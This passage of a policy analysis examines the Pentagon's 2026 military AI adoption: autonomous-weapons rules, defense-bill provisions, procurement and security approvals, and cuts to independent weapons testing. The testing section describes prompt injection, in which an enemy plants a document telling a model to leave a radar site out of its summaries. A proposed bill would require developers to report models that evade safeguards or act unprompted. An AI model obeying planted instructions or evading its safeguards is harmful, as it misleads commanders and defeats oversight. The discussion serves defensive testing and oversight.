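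On the first day of the Iran campaign, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven had targeted the school because of old information, since the building had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes him as blaming people who "failed to update a database" and others who built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal. If he is right, a rule about how much freedom a missile has would not have helped.

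Outsiders can't tell how much the reviews slow anything down. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to say which weapons had gone through them. Software updates are the most plausible source of delay. An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers them, which would be a serious burden for a drone that gets new software every few weeks. The reviewers could avoid much of this burden by approving a range of updates in advance. The directive also favors quick changes in one respect, since a weapon can't pass the second review until tests show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behavior.

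### The revision that Trump ordered

In his June memorandum, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive, and told him to review it annually after that. The White House text gives little detail on what should change. It calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, but also for consistency with the order's four pillars, one of which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

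Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the update would increase the risk of harm to civilians (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He was guessing, because there was no new text to judge. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions but not overhauling them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

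### The Senate committee's rules

Congress can set limits mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy and authorizes spending. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the language to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

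The draft would turn the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. It specifies that, to meet the standard, operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses in a central repository.

The Coons-Reed bill would go further than the directive by requiring the Pentagon to decide how much human judgment is appropriate for AI capabilities as well as for autonomous weapons (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). It could therefore cover targeting software like Maven.

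Two of the committee's rules are closer to outright bans. The Pentagon could not use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though it could still use AI to choose nuclear targets. It also could not use AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). As described, that rule is broader than Anthropic's limit, which covers only mass surveillance. But Liang considers the committee's protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

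The headline about killer robots is misleading, because the draft bans lethal force only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". An autonomous weapon that met this standard would be legal. Liang reports that the draft largely endorses these weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The contents list of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes both human oversight of the use of force and an "ecosystem" for AI agents "at scale and speed", and the committee apparently saw no conflict between them.

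Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, contributed the requirement that commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The committee adopted much of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a separate bill he had introduced on June 4. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that his amendment would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. It would at least stop Hegseth from dropping the human judgment standard, but he could still approve autonomous weapons under it.

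### The House version and the state of the bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved a much thinner version on June 5. It directs the Pentagon to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but lets it decide most of them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) finds the same contrast across the two bills, with the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. If the House language prevails, the law will address autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon will still be able to rewrite the actual limits.

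The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 to send its bill to the full Senate. Kelly voted against it despite his own amendment, because of its $1.15 trillion cost and what he saw as Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong limits. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so none of these rules was law and negotiators could still weaken or drop any of them.

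### Making developers report problems

In October, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a Senate bill that would regulate what developers tell the Pentagon but set no limits on how the armed forces use AI. The bill would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. That threshold is low enough to cover contracts the size of the four from 2025.

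These companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. They would also have to report when a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

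The Pentagon could still adopt AI quickly under the bill, since it could keep using a model while it learned about the problems. The bill would also give officials some of the information whose absence troubled the D.C. Circuit, though a company can report only the behavior it notices.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent reported on it on October 8. The Senate's defense bill has a section with almost the same title, on "insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance" for large AI contractors, so similar rules could also become law through the defense bill.

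### The speed objection to a statute

Advocates of speed can object that laws change more slowly than AI. A law written in 2026 might poorly suit a weapon that nobody had imagined that year, and the units that needed the weapon would have to wait for Congress to amend the law.

This difference is smaller than it looks for routine changes. The Pentagon took ten years to replace the first version of its own directive and has apparently missed a 90-day deadline to update the second, while Congress passes a defense act every year. But the deputy defense secretary can approve an exception in a day, which Congress can't do.

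Congress can address this by writing exceptions into the law. The Coons-Reed bill already contains some exemptions, and lawmakers could add a waiver for urgent need, like the one in the directive, and require the Pentagon to report each use. Congress has already taken up waivers in the fiscal 2026 defense law, whose notable provisions include an "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy," according to the research group LawAI. Any exception has to be narrow, though, because almost anything in a war can be called urgent.

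The Senate draft might need an exception for drones that lose their link. Under the directive, such a drone could pass review if it attacked only within a set time and area and otherwise stopped. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise it and intervene, which they can't do while an enemy is jamming the signal. A strict reading could rule out a weapon that the directive would allow, so the law should probably say what happens when the link fails.

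The objection also holds that an American law will not bind rivals. Trump wrote in June that competitors were using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Even if that is true, a limit puts the US at a disadvantage only if it forbids something that would have helped in a war. The ban on monitoring people in the United States gives China very little advantage, and China has itself said it will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. A rival could gain most from the rules on weapons, but those rules allow autonomous weapons.

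A law could also speed up some work by removing uncertainty. A company that needs four years to develop a drone wants to know which rules will apply when it finishes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time, and Trump has now ordered a review every year. But ARI also complains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is undefined. Copying the phrase into law would stop the Pentagon from changing it but leave its meaning unclear, so the company would gain more from the Senate's list of specific requirements.

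### A law compared with a contract

A law is more legitimate than a limit in a contract, because voters elect the people who write it and can read what it says. It would also address Hegseth's complaint about companies seizing a veto over military decisions. But Congress may never pass one, whereas Anthropic's limits were in force for about two years.

Contracts are much quicker to change. OpenAI added its surveillance terms within days. But this also makes contractual limits fragile, because the Pentagon can demand their removal at the next negotiation, as it did with Anthropic.

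Both kinds of limit are hard to enforce. Anthropic could easily miss a breach because it can't see into the Pentagon's networks, while OpenAI can at least block a request. A law binds every official, and military lawyers have to advise commanders to follow it, but someone harmed by a secret system will seldom know enough to sue. Congress would have to enforce the law mainly through hearings, budgets and reports. The Senate draft's target records and incident repository would help, but the draft also depends on the operational test director, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

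A law would also apply more widely, covering every developer's models and the software on board a drone. If Congress made it illegal for the Pentagon to use AI to track people in the United States, contracts with the "any lawful use" clause would no longer allow that use, and no company would have to negotiate for the limit.

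## Procurement safeguards and what slows adoption

The "blockers" that Hegseth told officials to eliminate in January 2026 included contracting and security approval. These two processes affect every AI system the Pentagon buys, while a developer's usage policy affects only customers who want to do something it forbids. The third premise of the speed argument is that safeguards are what slows adoption. If that is true, the delay should be easiest to find in contracting and security approval.

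### What the safeguards protect against

An authorization to operate protects the network that a program runs on. Before signing one, an official will want to know whether the program could, for example, send personnel files to an outside server or give an intruder a way in. The Pentagon also accredits the facilities that house its computers. According to Kane and Chaudhry, this takes six to 18 months for a facility the Pentagon owns, and more than two years for a classified or complex one.

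Competition and contract review protect the budget and reduce dependence on a single supplier. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit of 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, describes a case from the Army's next infantry combat vehicle, the XM-30. Vendors proposed annual license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle for its AI targeting software. The Army refused the fees, which would have cost more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles.

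Missing data rights have limited what agencies can do with AI. These rights are a procurement safeguard that determines who may use the data that goes into a system and the results that come out. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that finds storm damage in aerial images, but it hadn't secured the right to share the results with its federal and state partners. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon often pays for a system and then finds that the contract does not let it train new AI on data from its own operations.

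Maven is a more mixed case. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements, to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. This probably did get Maven started sooner, but officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the work depended on, because the contracts didn't specify them. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding the next contracts.

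GAO's auditors picked the 13 purchases for variety, and only four were the Pentagon's, so the sample can't show how common these problems are. But officials at every agency they interviewed described the same six difficulties: too few technical experts, data rights, slow contracting, defining requirements, testing, and unpredictable costs. Only slow contracting is mainly a complaint about rules, while the other five are mostly about things the agencies lacked, such as engineers who could judge a bid or a reliable way to test what they had bought.

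### The waiver board and the 30-day rule

Hegseth's main tool for removing such rules is the "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and is run by Emil Michael's branch. The board can waive rules or send obstacles up to the deputy defense secretary. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that, three days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and said the department would now treat barriers as "operational risks".

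His other tool is the 30-day target for new models, which the Department of War memorandum makes a "primary procurement criterion". The Pentagon is therefore supposed to choose suppliers largely by how fast they can deliver. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, predicts that buyers will give more weight to how often a company updates its models. A company that spent six weeks testing each new version on military tasks before delivering it could lose to one that delivered immediately.

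In June, Trump made fast delivery a priority across the national security agencies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from multiple vendors. Kane and Chaudhry say his order also sets a deadline of about a month.

The article *Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the January memorandum turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". That is a fair worry, because the board answers to Michael, whose job includes speeding up adoption. But a waiver, unlike a repeal, leaves the rule in place for the next program. It is hard to judge how the board has used its power. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has removed rules that should have gone long ago, but they don't name one that the board waived.

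In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Navy officer Sean Courtney contrasts the 30-day rule with the fiscal 2026 defense law, which the board can't waive. The law requires the Pentagon to set up cybersecurity frameworks for AI, teams to assess it, and a "sandbox", a closed environment for trying it out. It also requires a standard way to assess models and department-wide guidelines for buying them, according to LawAI. These could speed up later purchases, since each office would no longer have to invent its own method. But Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the deadlines for the sandbox and the main assessment team had passed without the Pentagon establishing either.

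### Where the rules do cause delay

The strongest argument for removing barriers concerns the authorization to operate. Kane and Chaudhry, who are otherwise critical of the Pentagon's approach, say that a single authorization can take 12 to 18 months. Reviewers examine a fixed version of the software, which made sense when programs rarely changed. A model that its developer updates every six weeks would have about eight new versions during a one-year review, so the approved version would be out of date.

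Each armed service may then repeat the work. Under "reciprocity", the Navy is supposed to accept an approval that the Army has granted, but in practice the second service often redoes the whole review. Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported getting an authorization in under six months. Congress has already written reciprocity into law, along with continuous authorization, in which officials monitor a program and its updates instead of starting again each time. These provisions favor faster adoption, but the Pentagon still needs to get its own offices to trust each other's reviews.

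Contracting is slow too. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, and by then the agency is no longer buying anything innovative. Army officials said the traditional pattern of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it doesn't fit AI.

Replicator, the program to field thousands of cheap drones, had delivered only hundreds by its deadline of August 2025, according to Steckler. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy. The armed services controlled the money and insisted on using their existing contracts, and two offices managed the main drone, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. Steckler also blames the country's weak manufacturing base, so better rules might have produced more drones but perhaps not thousands.

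The Pentagon could already avoid many of these rules before the board existed. It signed its July 2025 deals with four AI developers as "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing regulations. Such agreements are quick, but GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. Another fast route, a 2022 program, led to LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Its small manufacturer won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

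The arrival of new models on GenAI.mil gives some idea of how much the January measures changed. Hegseth said on January 12 that xAI's Grok would go live on the platform "later this month". In May, an official at CDAO still expected more models within the next few months (Federal News Network, *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide*, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT joined on August 31 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By then, both had cleared Impact Level 5, the security level for sensitive unclassified data.

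Grok was seven months late, even though the defense secretary had personally promoted the project. The delay is an imperfect test of the 30-day rule, because approving a new supplier is harder than approving an update from an existing one. Vincent doesn't give a reason for the delay, but the security work is a likely one. If so, the case supports the third premise, since a safeguard slowed adoption. It also suggests that a waiver is of limited use when officials still want the security work done.

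### The barriers a waiver cannot remove

Steckler's Carnegie study lists eight barriers to the spread of AI through the US military, using autonomous drones as its main case. He asks which of them would disappear in a major war. The table below uses his list and examples to assess which barriers a waiver could remove.

| Barrier | Example | Could a waiver remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' existing contracts | Mostly |
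| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout drone helicopter first flew a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019 | Partly, because a statute requires realistic field tests |
| Oversight of missions | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Partly, because the law of armed conflict still applies |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone, the Global Hawk | No |
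| Industrial capacity | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | No |
| Technical problems | The best object detection models perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | No |
| Integration into units | Replicator's drones arrived without guidance on how to use them | No |
| Culture | Army aviation treated drones as gadgets for helicopter pilots | No |

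A waiver could largely remove one of the eight barriers and part of two others. But this count doesn't measure how much delay each barrier causes. Steckler also chose drones partly because they are among the hardest cases. Chatbots don't need batteries or rare earth minerals, so bureaucracy probably causes a much larger share of the delay for office software.

Even software faces other constraints. Kane and Chaudhry, who write mostly about language models, name five shortages: staff, computing power, usable data, the ability to evaluate models, and authorizations. Only authorizations are mainly a matter of rules. A newly hired machine learning engineer, for example, has to wait most of a year for a security clearance. The Pentagon could shorten the wait by hiring more investigators, but few people would want it to waive the background check.

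Sometimes the intended users hesitate to adopt a system. A Navy officer told Steckler about a warship captain fighting Houthi forces off Yemen in 2024 who put off installing an AI software update that was ready, unsure about relying on the AI in combat. Nobody had trained the crew to fight with it or written doctrine for its use, and a board can't fix those problems by removing a requirement.

Removing procedures can also create new delays. The Pentagon recently abolished its slow system for setting formal requirements. Steckler approves of faster buying but says the old system helped clarify what the military needed, so companies may now be less sure what to build. The Pentagon also lost about 8% of its civilian workforce in 2025, which leaves fewer people to do the remaining reviews.

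### The July demonstrations

Hegseth gave his seven "pace-setting projects" until July 9, 2026, to hold their first demonstrations with users. The projects were a good test of his approach because senior officials were following them closely. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

The second claim is too strong. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon presented Agent Network on June 25 as the second of the seven projects. According to the Department of War announcement, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but don't select or strike targets themselves. The announcement mostly describes what the system will do, so it is weak evidence that anyone had demonstrated it.

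Swarm Forge also had an event planned before the deadline, for June 22–26 at Camp Blanding in Florida, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. If it went ahead, it probably counts as a first demonstration. GenAI.mil had been in use since December.

The other four projects cover simulation, turning technical intelligence into weapons, deterrence, and AI agents for office work. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a demonstration of any of them by early December. Some demonstrations may have taken place in secret, particularly for the two intelligence projects. The Pentagon therefore probably missed the deadline for some of the seven projects, but not for all of them.

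The projects may have missed the deadline because six months was too short, in which case the delay is weak evidence about safeguards. Or they may have run into problems that a waiver couldn't solve, such as a shortage of engineers or messy data, which would count against the third premise. A rule that the board failed to remove could also have caused the delay, but Hegseth had given these projects more help with rules than any others in the department.

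### Checking security and checking performance

Hegseth listed security authorizations and testing together as blockers, but security authorizations cover whether a program endangers the network that hosts it, while testing shows whether the program does what its supplier claims, in which conditions, and how it fails.

Suppose a supplier releases a new version of an image recognizer that runs on the same servers and opens no new connections. A security reviewer could reasonably approve it within days, but the new version might still mistake snow-covered trucks for missile launchers, and the security review would not reveal that. A very accurate recognizer could also fail the security review because it sent its images to an unprotected server.

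Kane and Chaudhry therefore propose speeding up the security approval and keeping the independent capability check. Models that change often would get provisional security approval by default, and the Pentagon would monitor them continuously while they ran. This would deal with most of the complaint about 12-to-18-month authorizations without putting an unproven model in a targeting team. But the Pentagon doesn't have enough people to do the capability check, partly because it cut its testing staff in 2025.

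The two checks are also harder to separate for language models than for image recognizers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. For instance, an enemy could plant a document telling the model to leave a certain radar site out of its summaries. Inspecting the servers won't find this security flaw, because it only shows up in how the model behaves. Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to look for it again in every new version. To do that within 30 days, the testers would need their tests ready before the model came out. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet.

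## Independent testing treated as an obstacle

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation ("the test office") is responsible for independent testing at the Pentagon. Lopez reports that Hegseth, in his January 12 speech, included testing among the barriers to adoption and said "we are blowing up these barriers". By then, Hegseth had cut the test office's civilian posts by about three-quarters.

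### Why Congress wanted an independent office

Congress created the office in 1983, after several weapons had failed in combat or in trials. The best known was the M16 rifle, which the armed forces had rushed to Vietnam without fixing known problems with jamming and ammunition. Soldiers and Marines died holding rifles that would not fire. A letter to Hegseth from two Democratic lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), also mentions the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which had failed its tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office.

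The armed services still run most of the trials themselves. An officer who finds that the Navy's new drone doesn't work has to tell the Navy, which wants the drone and controls the officer's career. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, writes in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that military testers "ultimately answer to the service". The director of the test office answers to the defense secretary and Congress instead. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*.

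The director can't stop a program, so the office's influence depends on people reading its reports, which Congress uses to decide what to fund. In March 2026, for example, the office reported that tests of Dark Eagle, the Army's hypersonic missile, had not produced enough data to judge whether it was effective, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). A committee deciding how many missiles to buy would want to know this, and the Army has little reason to publicize it.

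Congress also expanded the office's role in 1986, when it distrusted the Army's account of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Congress put the office in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive.

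### The reorganization of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the cuts on May 27, 2025, in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the Pentagon's ability to field the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He ended its contractor support within seven days and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

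Some people suspected another motive, because the office would have had to assess Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. The Pentagon told CNN that the decision had nothing to do with Golden Dome and was about "rooting out redundancies".

The office's work partly overlaps with that of the services' own testers. Congress wanted this overlap so that someone with no stake in a weapon would check the work of people who had a stake in it. The Pentagon could still have shown that particular tasks were wasteful, but according to the lawmakers' letter, as of May 2026 it had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

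The word "non-statutory" matters more for AI because the law does not explicitly require the office to oversee the fast-track programs that the services use for newer technology. It does require independent tests of major weapons before mass production. An office that keeps only its statutory work will therefore tend to stop overseeing the fastest-moving programs.

### The June 2026 audit

Between January and June 2026, GAO examined the memo's effects for its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the memo, reviewed Pentagon documents and interviewed officials, including the office's "action officers", who each assess a set of weapon programs.

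Hegseth's memo left the Pentagon's testing office with 30 civilian and 15 military posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives a lower starting count of 82 civilians, so the civilian cut was between 63% and 76%, depending on which count is used. A later Military Times article (2026) describes a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025, but the posts in the memo also total 45, so there may have been no recovery.

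The list of programs the office oversees shrank from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Some removals were routine, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had canceled or merged the program. In other cases the office decided a program no longer needed oversight, and it is hard to know how often a fully staffed office would have done the same.

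The XM7, the Army's new rifle, was among the programs that lost independent operational test oversight. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that the Pentagon's testing office now oversees only the rifle's live-fire testing. The failure of an earlier Army rifle was one of the main reasons Congress created the office.

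The office's oversight is thinnest for fast-track programs, which the Pentagon calls the "middle tier of acquisition". Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but in February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational tests. The office's legal mandate over these programs was already unclear before the cuts, so the cuts may not be the main cause of this gap. GAO suggested that Congress consider making the mandate explicit.

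The remaining staff took on more programs, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. They lost access to the Pentagon's central test data for about two months because Hegseth's order had stopped work on the contract with the nonprofit that manages the data. The office closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which sounds like the natural place for work on AI, but it set up a new cyber unit that could help test AI systems against attack.

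GAO concluded that the cuts had increased the risk of systems reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a system that had done so. Much of its evidence came from the action officers, who know the work best but have an interest in a bigger office. GAO also acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. Still, a year after the cuts, the lack of a confirmed failure is only slightly reassuring, because a flaw that nobody looked for would not be in the records the auditors read.

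Congress has since tried to protect the office. The fiscal 2026 defense law requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the director to do the job, but the Pentagon then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. The law also makes it harder to eliminate the "red teams" that attack a system's computers during operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

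### The withdrawn reports

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website, according to the watchdog group POGO (2026). Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story from August, says the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now need a military access card to use the collection.

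The Pentagon answered that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. This is a real concern, because a language model could go through 25 years of reports in an afternoon and find the same fault recurring in related radars.

But foreign intelligence services have had years to download the old reports, and POGO found on August 17 that anyone with the direct link could still open the files. POGO has since published its own copies. The concern applies better to future reports, and the law already addresses it by letting the director classify a report, as long as the director also gives Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling. POGO says a second law requires the Pentagon to publish such reports, and that their removal appears to be illegal.

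The Pentagon also kept the reports off its website after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Tom Christie, who ran the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work", and he favored putting the reports back. The Pentagon has not made clear whether future reports will appear only on the restricted site. If they do, the public may never see any evaluation the office makes of Maven's accuracy.

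### Why general-purpose models are hard to test

Even if the office's staff were restored, they would still have to work out how to test a language model. The requirements for a missile specify how far it must fly and what it must hit, so testers can fire it at such a target and count the misses. A language model has no comparable specification. Maven's users might ask the same model to translate an intercepted message, summarize 40 reports about a port or draft an order, and success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed at the others.

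Suppose the Pentagon wants to be 95% confident that a model makes a serious mistake less than 1% of the time on a particular task. Testers would need about 300 trials without a serious mistake, because a model that made one exactly 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing 40 tasks would take 12,000 trials. If each answer takes five minutes to check, five full-time reviewers would need about five weeks, which is longer than the 30 days Hegseth allows for getting a new model to users. Software can grade some answers and save much of this time, but someone has to check its grading too.

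The developer may release a new version a few weeks later. The old test results don't fully apply to it, because the training that improved the model's translations could have made its summaries worse.

A buyer without its own tests has to rely largely on the benchmark scores that developers publish. Developers choose which scores to release, their models may have been trained on similar questions, and few benchmarks resemble military work. The government has another source of evidence. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give it new models before release so that its scientists could look for security flaws. The department later removed the details from its website, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. These tests are independent of the developers, but a model could pass them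 and still be bad at summarizing intelligence.

A sound test would examine one job at a time. For a model that summarizes overnight reports for an intelligence team, the testers would write down before the trial which errors count as serious, such as leaving out a missile launcher or inventing one, and how many they would tolerate. Several teams would then work through reports the developer had never seen. Some teams would use the model and others would not, because the model has to do better than the staff do now. Some reports would contradict each other, and a few would contain hidden instructions meant to mislead the model.

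People from outside the program would count the errors, note which ones the teams caught, and record the conditions that caused them. For each new version of the model, they could rerun a smaller set of old and new cases and repeat the full trial if the scores changed much. The Pentagon's 2024 manual already requires testing image recognizers on unseen data and with real users, and much of this would extend that practice to language models.

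### Three bodies that Congress required

The fiscal 2026 defense law, enacted in December 2025, told the Pentagon to set up three bodies that could do some of this work.

| Body | Main task | Deadline to set it up | Next deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox task force | Coordinate closed environments where staff can try out, build and evaluate models | April 1, 2026 | Brief Congress by August 1, 2026 |
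| Evaluation team | Write a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models | June 1, 2026 | Finish it by June 1, 2027; the Pentagon must assess major systems by January 1, 2028 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Set policy for adopting and governing AI more advanced than today's | April 1, 2026 | Report to Congress by January 31, 2027 |

Kane and Chaudhry noted in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for the sandbox and the evaluation team. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30 that the steering committee existed. There still seemed to be none in early December, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce the committee, so it may have met privately.

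Meanwhile, the Pentagon created a task force that the law did not require. In May it started a 180-day pilot that places AI experts in military units to speed up their use of GenAI.mil, according to Collins (2026). The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts as of February, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

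The evaluation team would be useful but not independent. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) puts the head of CDAO in charge of the team, and CDAO also promotes adoption. The law requires members from across the Pentagon, including the officials who buy systems for the services. It does not mention the test director, though Hegseth could add the director.

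The timetable is also slow. A model updated every six weeks will go through about 17 new versions between the law's passage and the deadline for the first assessments. Those assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, which includes Maven but could exclude drone software used by a few elite teams. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

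### Whether the old testing was too slow

The Pentagon's testers have traditionally waited for a finished system and then run one large trial. This can work for a ship that will serve for 30 years, but a language model would be out of date by the end of the trial, as it would after a year-long security review. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made a broader complaint in his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May 2026 (Stanley, 2026). He wrote that older programs kept users away from the people building their tools, and too often delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problem. Maven's engineers instead worked beside the analysts and changed the software as they learned how the analysts made decisions.

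Some of the Pentagon's critics agree with part of this. The lawmakers who objected to the cuts cite a December 2025 GAO report, which found that the Pentagon's test policies largely left out good practices such as involving testers early. So the old system needed changing, whether or not Hegseth's changes were the right ones.

Hegseth defended his broader approach to buying weapons in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was willing to waste more money on failed purchases so that troops would go without good equipment less often. The trade is sensible as long as the Pentagon finds the failures before troops depend on the equipment. Operational testing is one of the main ways it finds them, so cutting the tests can increase the operational risk that Hegseth wants to decrease.

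In his statement, Stanley blames the old delays on programs that were cut off from their users, not on independent testers. According to Responsible Statecraft, independent assessments have found that operational testing does not unduly delay weapons. That may be true of ships and missiles but not of a model that is out of date in six weeks. GAO suggests involving testers early, but that requires people who can work with a program from the start, and an office with 30 civilians can do that for very few programs.

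The other alternative to a large trial is to learn from live use, which Stanley counts among the advantages the Pentagon offers industry. This works well for obvious failures, such as a drone crash, but badly when an image recognizer misses a launcher under a camouflage net, because the analyst sees no alert and has nothing to report. To find such errors, someone has to hide a launcher in a known place and check whether the software detects it.

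Stanley told the subcommittee that after the Iran campaign, the question about the Pentagon's AI was "not whether it works" but how to extend it to more than three million users. He cited the number of targets struck and the time saved, but not how many targets the software had missed or misidentified.

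## How unreliable systems reduce military advantage

Missed and misidentified targets matter to the argument for rapid adoption because a force that adopts an unreliable system early may fight worse than it would have with a slower one.

### How errors cost a force

Unreliable systems can waste munitions. If software labels a bus as a missile launcher and a crew attacks it, the force has used up a missile and the real launcher can still fire. This matters most in a long war against an equally strong enemy, when munitions run short. Some errors also kill the force's own people or its allies. Kane and Chaudhry cite the Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

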